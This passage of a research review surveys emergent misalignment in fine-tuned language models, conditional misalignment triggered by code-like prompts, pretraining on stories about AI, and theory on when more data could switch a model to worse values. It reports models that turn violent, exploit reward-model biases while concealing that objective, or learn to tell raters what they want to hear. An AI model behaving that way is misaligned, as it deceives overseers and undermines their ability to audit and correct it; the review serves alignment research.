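Schreiber and Goldstein made this comparison for GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the endings. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure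 code.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), showed it with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. For models that became misaligned, the researchers looked for the last saved copy whose scores did not differ significantly from those of its secure-code counterpart.

| Model and run | Last step without detected broad misalignment | Share of the insecure-code skill learned by then |
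|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |

The whole run lasted about 40 steps. In most cases the model started writing insecure code before it began to behave badly elsewhere. This looks like a switch from the narrow solution to the broad one, judging by the model's behaviour on inputs where the two differ. The experiment varied the number of training steps, t, but each step used 128 new examples, so the number of examples, n, grew as well, reaching about 1,000 by step 8.

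The order varied. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness, which fell in one run when the model had learned only 6% of the coding skill, and in another before the model had made any measurable progress. They call this pattern "generalize-first" and the more common one "solve-then-generalize".

Training on reckless medical advice gave a different result again. All 12 models tested became misaligned, on average after learning only about 39% of the task. No saved copy that had learned at least 90% of the task still scored normally on the test. The test is less informative here, because many of its sentences concern safety and harm. A model that had learned only the narrow solution, giving reckless medical advice, might do badly on some of them, so a bad score does not clearly show whether a model learned the narrow solution or the general one.

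One possible reason a model moves to the broad solution after it has learned the task is that it has not finished fitting the data. A model that already writes insecure code reliably can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, as in modular addition. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. They then tried to steer a 32-billion-weight model trained on risky financial advice towards a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower loss. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and it did not vary the amount of data.

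Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with GPT-4o. Cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the coding skill. The two results are compatible if a model can perform well at the task while its loss is still fairly high. On that reading, the low learning rate stopped GPT-4o early on its way to the broad solution rather than leading it to a different one.

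### Is the change abrupt?

Turner and colleagues reported an abrupt transition in 2025. They froze a model's original weights and trained a very small addition called an adapter. Truong (2026) notes in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* that the adapter learned the direction that produces misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, and that the change was visible in the adapter's weights as well as in the model's behaviour.

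Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce this reliably. They trained the same kind of adapter on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, using risky financial advice. To find turning points, they compared the adapter's movement in the five steps before each point with that in the five steps after. The adapter turned sharply near step 200, but this did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate. It made many such turns later in training, whether the model was getting better or worse.

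Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100. A steady decline in scores could therefore look like a jump in misaligned answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with all-or-nothing scoring of abilities. The failed replication concerns one model and one dataset, so it does not rule out abrupt transitions in other models or datasets. But it suggests that a turn in the weights is an unreliable sign of a change in character.

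### Mixing good and bad examples

Developers are more likely to have a large dataset with a few bad examples than one made up entirely of them. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. With code, it appeared only at 75% and was mild. The number of bad examples rose along with their share, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

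The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The internal change therefore began before the apparent threshold in the score. The score also came from a strict grader, which could miss small changes in the answers.

Dubiński and colleagues found that a model's character can change much more than ordinary questions reveal. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers to everyday requests. Then they asked the models the same questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string inside a template.

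| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, asked normally | GPT-4o, with the template | GPT-4.1, with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% (GPT-4o), below 2.1% (GPT-4.1) | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% (GPT-4o), below 2.1% (GPT-4.1) | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models had learned a third solution, which was to behave badly when the prompt resembled the bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues identified this behavior directly by changing the prompt, and they call it conditional misalignment. It is broader than the narrow solution because the bad answers concerned much more than code. It appeared even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

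The theory helps explain this result. A model that behaves badly everywhere makes errors on the ordinary conversations in the mixture, so those conversations count against the broad solution, just as counterexamples count against a shortcut. They don't count against conditional misalignment, because none of them looks like a coding task. Good answers to general questions in a code-like format would count against it.

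It may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions with 75% insecure code, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none with 90%. Wang and colleagues mixed the insecure code with secure code that answered similar requests, so the prompt gave the model little indication of when to behave badly. The two groups also used different graders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

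In another experiment, every recipe for a fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions when 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes. But when the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rates for other sea-related questions were lower, at 4.3% and 1.4%, but they also rose with the share of poisonous recipes.

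Whether there is a threshold therefore depends on the test. On ordinary questions, models trained on 90% insecure code showed almost no misalignment, while those trained on 100% showed the original effect. With the template, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code and was already high at 20%. The pattern was less regular on individual questions. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Runs with six seeds at each of three shares confirmed that this rise and fall was more than noise.

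The choice of good examples matters too. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four ways of letting a model learn a narrow bad behaviour without the broad one. The best method overall was to mix in ordinary instruction data, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted it. Such examples are more likely than random ones to separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one, though a model that passes a standard test could still be conditionally misaligned.

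### Training a misaligned model on good data

A few good examples might reverse the effect of the bad ones. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than after training on secure code. Good data from another field thus seems to have suppressed the broad misalignment but removed less of the narrow behaviour the model was first trained on.

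Rao and colleagues at first saw the model recover even faster, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice, and further bad data did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the experiment had not separated the effect of the examples' content from the effect of their length. After the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

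Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless answers in a single pass, so n and t increased together. Even after 10,000 examples, the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues, although they could pass the usual questions. The good data had changed which solution the models used in ordinary conversation but had left another in place for prompts that resembled the insecure code.

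### Pretraining on stories about AI

Fine-tuning strengthens or weakens characters that a model has already learned, so developers might also try to change the characters it learns in pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens and varying what the text said about AI systems. One version used ordinary web text, and another removed most discussion of AI. Two more added synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faced a difficult choice, acting well in one version and badly in the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text, or 5.5 billion tokens.

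Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which served a misaligned goal, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the "article" questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the "textbook" questions, so these tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
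|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a large effect, including on the textbook questions, while the bad documents had little effect, and none on the textbook questions. Random choice would score 50%, so the results for ordinary text and for bad documents may partly reflect the lack of a clear preference. Both sets of questions share a format and come from the same question-writing model, so the textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalisation.

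Tice and colleagues varied the content of about 1% of the training text. Their main experiment compared only that amount with none, so it cannot show the amount at which the model would switch from one behavior to the other. From the model's choices on the test, they infer a change in what it expects an AI assistant to do, but they do not identify a separate solution inside the network.

All the models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, some of them about safety. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text, so the benefit persisted. Adding good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining gave most of the same benefit, which suggests that a developer would not have to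 restart pretraining. General ability fell by at most four percentage points.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a less encouraging test with a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. After ordinary pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training.

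On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On most tests of conversation, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests that had the models carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could solve only by cheating, their averages did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents on both kinds of test, and improved almost all the conversation scores.

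The bad documents produced a puzzling result in both studies. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model pretrained on them was less misaligned after further training than the one pretrained on ordinary text. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, which helps it learn good behaviour later. If so, what a model learns from such text depends partly on the training that follows, and a test straight after pretraining could give the opposite result from one run after further training.

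OpenAI also used much less text than Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens or roughly a sixteenth as much, and acknowledges that this may have been too little. The two studies also differed in their models, later training and tests. An experiment that trained copies of the same model on different amounts of text, then gave each the same reinforcement learning, could show whether more text has lasting effects.

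## Could a switch leave a model with worse values?

The experiments on insecure code and on stories about AI changed the kind of text a model trained on. The theory of switches raises a different worry, that a developer could keep adding data of the same kind and end up with a model that has worse values. The closest experimental case is OLMo 3, which gave way to users more often as its preference data grew, though that change was gradual and incomplete. The general worry rests on an argument with five premises:

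1. Solutions with different values can fit the training data about equally well.
2. One of these solutions is simpler, and another has a slightly lower loss.
3. Training weighs loss against complexity roughly as singular learning theory predicts.
4. The amount of training data passes the crossover point between them.
5. Ordinary tests miss the change.

Here, "values" describes a model's behaviour, not something hidden inside it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that a language model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from training. Two solutions differ in values if they pursue different objectives on the inputs where they behave differently.

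The premises don't determine whether the simpler or the more accurate solution has better values. If the simpler one does, enough training data could switch the model to worse values, but if the more accurate one does, the risk is having too little data to cause the switch.

### Too little data

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for the first danger. They imagine a developer who writes a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications for an AI system, which together single out one way of behaving. The aligned solution then has the lowest possible loss, but it is probably complex because it has to represent many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. The posterior favours the heuristic below the crossover point, even though the data specify the aligned behaviour perfectly. Above that point, it favours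 the aligned solution and, in their words, we "get what we asked for".

The simple solution could be worse than a clumsy version of the intended one. Some sub-goals help with almost any aim, so a network might learn them from many kinds of data. A very capable system might also learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and start to sideline them while appearing to respect their input. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that developers often shrink a finished model, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, so that it can run on phones or robots. This usually reduces complexity but loses some accuracy, so it could favour the heuristic again.

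They offer this as a proof of concept and do not measure the complexity of any aligned or misaligned solution. Their main evidence that gradient descent can follow the predicted order comes from Carroll and colleagues' line-fitting networks. In those networks, the accurate and complex solution was the memorising one, which did worse on new tasks, so a lower training loss does not always go with the behaviour a developer wants.

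### Too much data

The aligned solution has the lowest loss only if the training labels, the answers that training treats as correct, are right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines what can happen when the people who provide the labels cannot see everything that matters. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show after a series of actions. Another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to judge from the video.

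The reporter could learn to answer in either of two ways. A direct translator puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person watching would believe.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
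| A thief takes it in plain view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps it for a fake that looks perfect on camera | Gone | Safe | Safe |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, both reporters have the same loss. If the data also contain the third, the human simulator has a lower loss because it matches the person's wrong label. Christiano and colleagues conclude that any systematic error by the labellers gives the human simulator this advantage. Random errors do not, because neither reporter can predict them.

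A language model trained on human ratings can likewise either answer honestly or predict which answer the rater will reward. If honest answering is simpler, the posterior favours it when there is little data. Each further batch of labels with the same systematic errors then shifts the posterior towards predicting the rater, until it favours that solution instead. More data then makes the model worse, which is the reverse of the case that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe.

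### Which solution is simpler?

The direction of the effect depends on which solution is simpler, and on whether the labels are right where the two disagree.

| Simpler solution | Training labels | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answering | No systematic errors | Favours honest answering throughout |
| Honest answering | Some systematic errors | Favours honest answering at first, then predicting the rater |
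| Predicting the rater | Right, but with no questions that would fool the rater | Favours predicting the rater throughout |
| Predicting the rater | Right, even on some questions that would fool the rater | Favours predicting the rater at first, then honest answering |
| Predicting the rater | Some systematic errors | Favours predicting the rater throughout |

Christiano and colleagues find no general answer to whether a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator. The translator may be simpler when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the translator grows as the predictor's concepts differ more from ours, while the simulator's size depends only on how people think. If the predictor tracks atoms, for example, the translator needs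 a long chain of definitions to get from atoms to the number of people in a room.

They make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three short rules. In their version, people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain what they see with a few kinds of object, each with its own typical movement. A direct translator must store the exact cell pattern behind every kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. A human simulator stores only people's rules about how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the patterns are large enough, the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.

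The simulator may need even less in practice, since a predictor that has learned about human behaviour already contains a model of people, which the reporter could reuse. This seems especially likely in language models, because pretraining teaches them to predict what people write.

Penalizing the unwanted solution does not easily reverse the order. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a bad reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. When the human simulator is much simpler than the direct translator, this kind of reporter is also simpler than the direct translator.

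All these examples come from Christiano and colleagues' deliberate search for the worst case, in which they reject a training method as soon as they can describe one possible situation where it fails. The examples therefore show that predicting the rater could be simpler than answering honestly, but not how likely that is. They also measure complexity by the length of a description, which may not match the local learning coefficient. Nobody has measured either the loss or the complexity of honest answering in a large model. This rules out a forecast for any particular model, but it doesn't make the assumed trade-off implausible, since human labels contain some systematic errors, which are enough to give honest answering and predicting the rater different losses. We don't know whether honest answering is the simpler of the two, and the answer could change as predictors grow.

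### How label errors move the crossover

A hypothetical example shows how far better labels can postpone a switch. Suppose honest answering has a local learning coefficient 50 lower than predicting the rater, but predicting the rater has a loss 0.02 lower because of systematic errors in the labels. The crossover condition gives n / log n = 50 / 0.02 = 2,500, which puts the crossover near 25,000 examples. If more careful labelling cut the loss gap to 0.002, the ratio would rise to 25,000 and the crossover would move to about 317,000 examples.

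| n | Gain from predicting the rater, gap 0.02 | Gain from predicting the rater, gap 0.002 | Its cost in complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 461 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 50 | 506 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 576 |
| 317,000 | 6,340 | 634 | 633 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 691 |

The posterior favours predicting the rater once the gain exceeds the cost, so better labels postpone the crossover but do not remove it.

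Suppose honest answering incurs an extra loss of 8 on each systematically wrong label and almost none elsewhere. A gap of 0.02 then means that 0.25% of the labels are systematically wrong, and a gap of 0.002 means 0.025%. At the crossover, the first dataset contains about 63 such labels and the second about 79, so the number of errors matters far more than their share. A developer who makes errors ten times rarer but collects twenty times as many examples ends up with twice as many errors.

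Christiano and colleagues suggest a stricter standard. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they reason, developers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the data will probably contain no errors. For a billion examples, the same standard would require an error rate of about one in a billion. The invented example allows more errors because honest answering starts with the advantage of being simpler, and with 10,000 examples it takes about 58 wrong labels to cancel that advantage.

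Christiano and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the effect of errors. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and developers could recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. They expect such methods to help a lot, and consider the human simulator's simplicity advantage the harder problem.

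The numbers in the example are arbitrary, which weakens the premise that real datasets pass the crossover. If the complexity gap were 5,000 instead of 50 and the loss gap stayed the same, the crossover would come at about 3.8 million examples, far more than the number of preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. So we can't conclude from the theory that any particular model has passed the crossover, or that a larger dataset would stay below it.

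### Do models copy their supervisors' errors?

It is also doubtful that training weighs loss against complexity as the theory predicts, since gradient descent may never leave a solution that the posterior no longer favours. In reinforcement learning, the examples are also not independent, because the model's actions help determine its later training data. But researchers can test one part of the argument without relying on the theory, by checking directly whether a capable model learns its supervisor's mistakes.

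In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. When the difference in ability was large, the strong models overfitted to the weak models' errors, even during a single pass through the data. The researchers compared each strong student with its weak supervisor and with a strong model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of the gap between those two the student closed. For large differences in ability, stopping training at the best moment improved this measure by 15%, but the researchers could identify that moment only with correct labels. With a different loss function, the improvement was about 5%.

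In a single pass, every training step brings new examples, so past a certain point, more weakly labelled data made these students worse at the real task, much as the reverse case predicts. The experiment does not separate n from t, and imitating some of the supervisor's errors is not the same as switching to predicting the supervisor in general. It is still the most direct evidence that capable models can move toward that.

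Theory suggests that more data of the same kind would not correct the problem. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses regression with a biased supervisor and finds that training a student on the supervisor's labels does not produce a consistent estimator. This means the student's answers need not approach the truth, however many labels it is trained on.

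Simply filtering out the wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the strong model generalises badly to hard ones, as Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* Honest answers and predictions of the supervisor's answers are also most likely to differ on hard questions. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions. On mathematics tests it closed up to 100% of the gap for some models, so a developer who can improve the data need not accept the supervisor's errors.

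*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that, among linear learners, a student inherits only the parts of a supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. If the result carries over to neural networks, a limited model might not learn a rater's bias that a more capable model would.

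Using several raters does not necessarily solve this. Li and Cai prove that disagreement between supervisors gives no information about an error they all share. They describe two worlds in which the unlabelled data and the supervisors' answers are identical but the best supervisor differs. A modest number of labels known to be correct can distinguish the two worlds.

### A model trained to please reward models

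Marks and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn to aim for approval, a broader behaviour than copying particular errors. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even where it does not belong. Another was that they give lower scores to answers that advise the user to see a doctor.

The researchers continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, on synthetic documents that described all 52 biases as real. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reward the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model could earn this reward by learning 47 separate habits or by learning to do whatever it believes reward models favour. The five remaining biases distinguish these possibilities, because the training never rewarded the model for exploiting them.

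The model began to exploit the five held-out biases as well. In a second test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that contain blocks of code. The model tended to add such a block when it answered a question about a different article. To check that it had not just become more suggestible, the researchers also used articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model adopted the reward models' preferences more often than those of the other groups. Copies that had not been trained on the synthetic documents showed much less of this behaviour, so what the model had learned about reward models mattered.

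This result is good evidence that solutions with different values can fit the same training data. A list of habits and a general drive to please reward models both fit the rewarded behaviour, and the model learned something close to the general drive. The result also makes the human simulator less hypothetical, since the model used knowledge about its judges to decide how to behave in new cases.

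The researchers constructed this case deliberately, so it cannot show how often ordinary training would have the same result. Their documents stated the biases outright, while a model in ordinary training would have to infer its raters' preferences from scattered evidence. They also chose rewards that favoured the objective and trained the model to conceal it. They did not vary n, so the experiment contains no crossover and cannot show that more data would make a model switch from answering honestly to pursuing reward.

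### Are values separate solutions?

The free-energy formula compares distinct regions of settings, but a model's values may be a loose collection of habits, some of which conflict. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a model with one objective can also have others. If a model's values are mixed in this way, there may be no single honest solution for a dishonest one to replace.

The argument doesn't require a single switch. At intermediate n, Chan and colleagues' networks used recall for common classes and the prompt for rare ones. A language model could likewise start predicting the rater on topics where raters often make the same mistake, while still answering honestly on others, so that its values got worse one topic at a time. A gradual change would be somewhat less dangerous than a sudden one, because developers would have more opportunities to notice it.

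### Does pretraining decide the matter?

A language model sees far more text in pretraining than in any later stage, and may already have a well-developed concept of truth, so a few wrong labels might have little effect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) supports this view with a case where the model had access to better answers than its human supervisors could give. On a task where pretrained models far outperform people, five human annotators were right 60% of the time. A method that used no human labels and relied on the model's own concepts reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Prompting with the human labels was less accurate than this method.

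The method works only for concepts that are prominent in the model. It failed when the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, because nothing in pretraining connects a poem's quality with that word. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found a more worrying limit. Earlier tests had mostly used data in which no other feature stood out more than truth. When they built datasets in which another feature did stand out more, none of the methods they tried performed reliably, and combining methods helped only partly. In a model trained on human writing, one plausible rival to truth is what people would say.

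The theory treats an initial preference for honesty as a head start. In the invented example with a loss gap of 0.02, a head start of 100 points from pretraining, which corresponds to odds of e¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of honest answering, would move the crossover only from about 25,000 examples to about 31,000. Honest answering would need a head start of more than 19,000 points to remain favoured at a million examples.

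Pretraining could protect a model better than this calculation suggests. Later training starts from the pretrained weights and may only find solutions near them, just as Chen and colleagues' networks never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The experiments with stories about AI don't settle this. Such text had a lasting effect in Tice and colleagues' study, but in OpenAI's it had a smaller effect than reinforcement learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to other research in which safety fine-tuning was easy to undo, which suggests that later training often makes shallow changes. That could limit both the harm from bad labels and the benefit from good ones.

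### Is testing enough?

Testing could miss bad values, though developers might expect it to catch them because they have made language models useful and fairly well behaved without a theory of how data shapes them. People, or models trained on their judgements, mark many of the tests, so a model that predicts its raters' judgements would do well on them. A better test uses questions that would fool a rater but whose answers the testers know, as tests of sycophancy do with facts.

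Christiano and colleagues examine the limits of this approach. One person could secretly tamper with the diamond's cameras and then label the outcome correctly, while others see only the video. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent, because that reporter would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. For current models, someone can still answer most of the important questions.

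Auditors can also look beyond a model's answers. Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who did not know its objective. Three had access to its weights and a sample of the training data, and all three discovered the objective, after 1.5 to 31 total hours of work. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed after more than 70 hours. The successful teams found the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01% of the pretraining sample they received. Values that emerged from many small influences would leave no such documents to find. But the researchers had trained this model to keep its objective secret, and an ordinary model might be easier to question.

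Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use an analogy to answer the case for testing. Engineers built early steam engines by trial and error, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to investigations and eventually to a theory of heat. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that nuclear reactors could not run safely without such theory. The analogy supports developing theory for systems that operate far outside familiar conditions. Trial and error is less dependable for AI than for steam engines, though, because a model that tells its raters what they want to hear is harder to notice than a burst boiler.

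Others doubt that anyone can understand networks well enough for this, and would rather work on safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that sparse autoencoders have already found interpretable structure in large language models, though they accept that the understanding needed for safety may not be achievable. The audit partly supports both views. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning could have found the same documents.

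## Foreseeing and steering a switch

The auditors in Marks and colleagues' study examined a finished model. A developer can also watch for a switch during training, and may be able to predict one or push the network towards the better solution. The methods differ mainly in how much the developer must know beforehand about the competing solutions.

### Separating tests during training

The easiest method is to write inputs on which the two behaviors give different outputs, such as the flipped-label prompts for in-context learning, and run them on every saved checkpoint. The tests have to continue after the desired behavior appears.

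*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites experiments in which networks that had grokked later fell back to chance on the test questions while their training accuracy stayed perfect. Language models can lose abilities too. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) examined saved copies of a 70-million-weight Pythia model and found that its score for the attention pattern that continues repeated sequences fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in pretraining.

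A single good test result is also not enough to show that a model has made a lasting switch. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers on 50 bracket strings to track how deeply the brackets were nested. At a high learning rate, test accuracy crossed the 98% mark between 80 and 87 times in each of three runs. One network first passed 98% at step 900 but did not stay above it for three tests in a row until step 11,900. Howe adds that the pass mark should be a fixed number, because a mark set at half of each run's best score failed when a single late outlier raised the best score.

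### Extrapolating from small runs

Separating tests detect a switch once it has begun. To predict one, a developer can train many small networks on a grid of values of n and M, using several seeds for each pair, and record which solution each network ends with. The developer can then fit a boundary between the solutions and extend it to the planned run. This requires a formula for the boundary, such as the crossover condition from singular learning theory or the replacement-time formula from the line-fitting experiments.

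In the invented bracket example, Equal-Count has a loss of 5 on each separating string, and Nested's local learning coefficient is 10 higher than Equal-Count's.

| Share of training strings that separate the rules | Crossover from Equal-Count to Nested |
|---|---|
| 1% | n ≈ 1,460 |
| 0.1% | n ≈ 19,800 |
| 0.01% | n ≈ 248,000 |
| None | never |

A developer who had measured only the first two crossovers would find that cutting the share tenfold raised the crossover 13.6-fold. Applying the same factor again gives about 269,000 for the third mixture, within 10% of the formula's value. But this estimate holds only if nothing else changes. If the planned run used a larger network in which Nested's coefficient was 20 higher, the crossover would come at about 527,000.

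Real runs differ from small ones in many such ways. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that, in a simple mathematical setting, whether and when grokking occurs depends jointly on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, the regularisation (penalties such as weight decay) and the number of examples relative to the dimension of the data. A boundary fitted only to the number of examples can therefore move when any of the other factors changes. It can also move when the planned run starts from a model that has already learned one of the solutions, because networks in the ungrokking experiments kept the general rule on far less data than they needed to learn it.

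An exponent fitted over a narrow range of learning rates can be misleading. Xu fitted a power law relating the length of an early warning to the time a network took to grok. Three learning rates gave an exponent of 0.91, and adding three more gave 1.13. If grokking took a hundred times as long, the warning would be 66 times as long under the first exponent and 182 times as long under the second.

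Before relying on the boundary, it is sensible to fit it to the smaller runs in the grid and check whether it predicts the larger ones. This would catch a wrong slope, but not a solution that only a bigger network can learn, such as following paths too long for a two-layer transformer.

### Early warnings of grokking

A developer may also be able to predict a switch from changes inside the network. One candidate measure is the local learning coefficient, which Wang and Murfet note researchers have already estimated for models with about a billion weights. It is an unreliable warning sign so far, because in the line-fitting networks it jumped near the turning point for some values of M but hardly changed for others.

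Most attempts at early warning concern grokking. A useful warning signal has a long lead time (the number of steps between the alarm and the change) and gives few false alarms in runs where the change never comes. Many studies report only the lead time.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) tracked whether a network's internal activity became more similar for questions with the same answer and more distinct for questions with different answers. In eight runs on modular multiplication, this measure signaled grokking 500 to 1,300 steps in advance, and 950 on average. The total size of the weights, which researchers often watch, changed about 450 steps after grokking. A signal based on slow trends in the gradient came anywhere from 2,300 steps before grokking to 6,500 steps after it. All eight networks grokked, so the runs don't show how often the measure would give a false alarm. The method also needs correct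 answers to questions outside the training set.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over its possible directions. In all ten runs, this spread fell below a threshold before the network grokked, on average 1,020 steps earlier. But it also collapsed in simpler networks that never grokked. A formula for the time remaining until grokking gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a margin of 6,000 steps either way.

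Xu's measure compares the weights after updating on two batches of training examples in one order with the weights after updating in the opposite order. A large difference means that the loss surface is strongly curved. The measure triggers an alarm when it has risen tenfold and reached a minimum absolute level. On a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 runs and never came in the other. The lead time ranged from 800 to 112,000 steps, largely because the learning rates differed. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, so the minimum level has to prevent false alarms in such runs.

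*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) shows the drawback of an early alarm most clearly. The researchers tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the right answers on 100 training questions, and fitted a simple model to how these changed. The alarm went off when the fit became much worse than usual for that run.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 12) | Median lead time |
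|---|---|---|---|
| Error 5 times the usual level, once | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| Error 10 times the usual level, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
| Error 20 times the usual level, once | 2 | 3 | not reported |

On another group of seeds, the middle rule identified none of the grokking runs. There were too few runs to estimate the rates precisely, but the threshold worked on one group of seeds and failed on another, so it is not ready for use.

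These warnings may also be hard to apply to other tasks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that outside algorithmic tasks, researchers produce grokking artificially by starting training with greatly enlarged weights.

### Forecasting an ability in a single run

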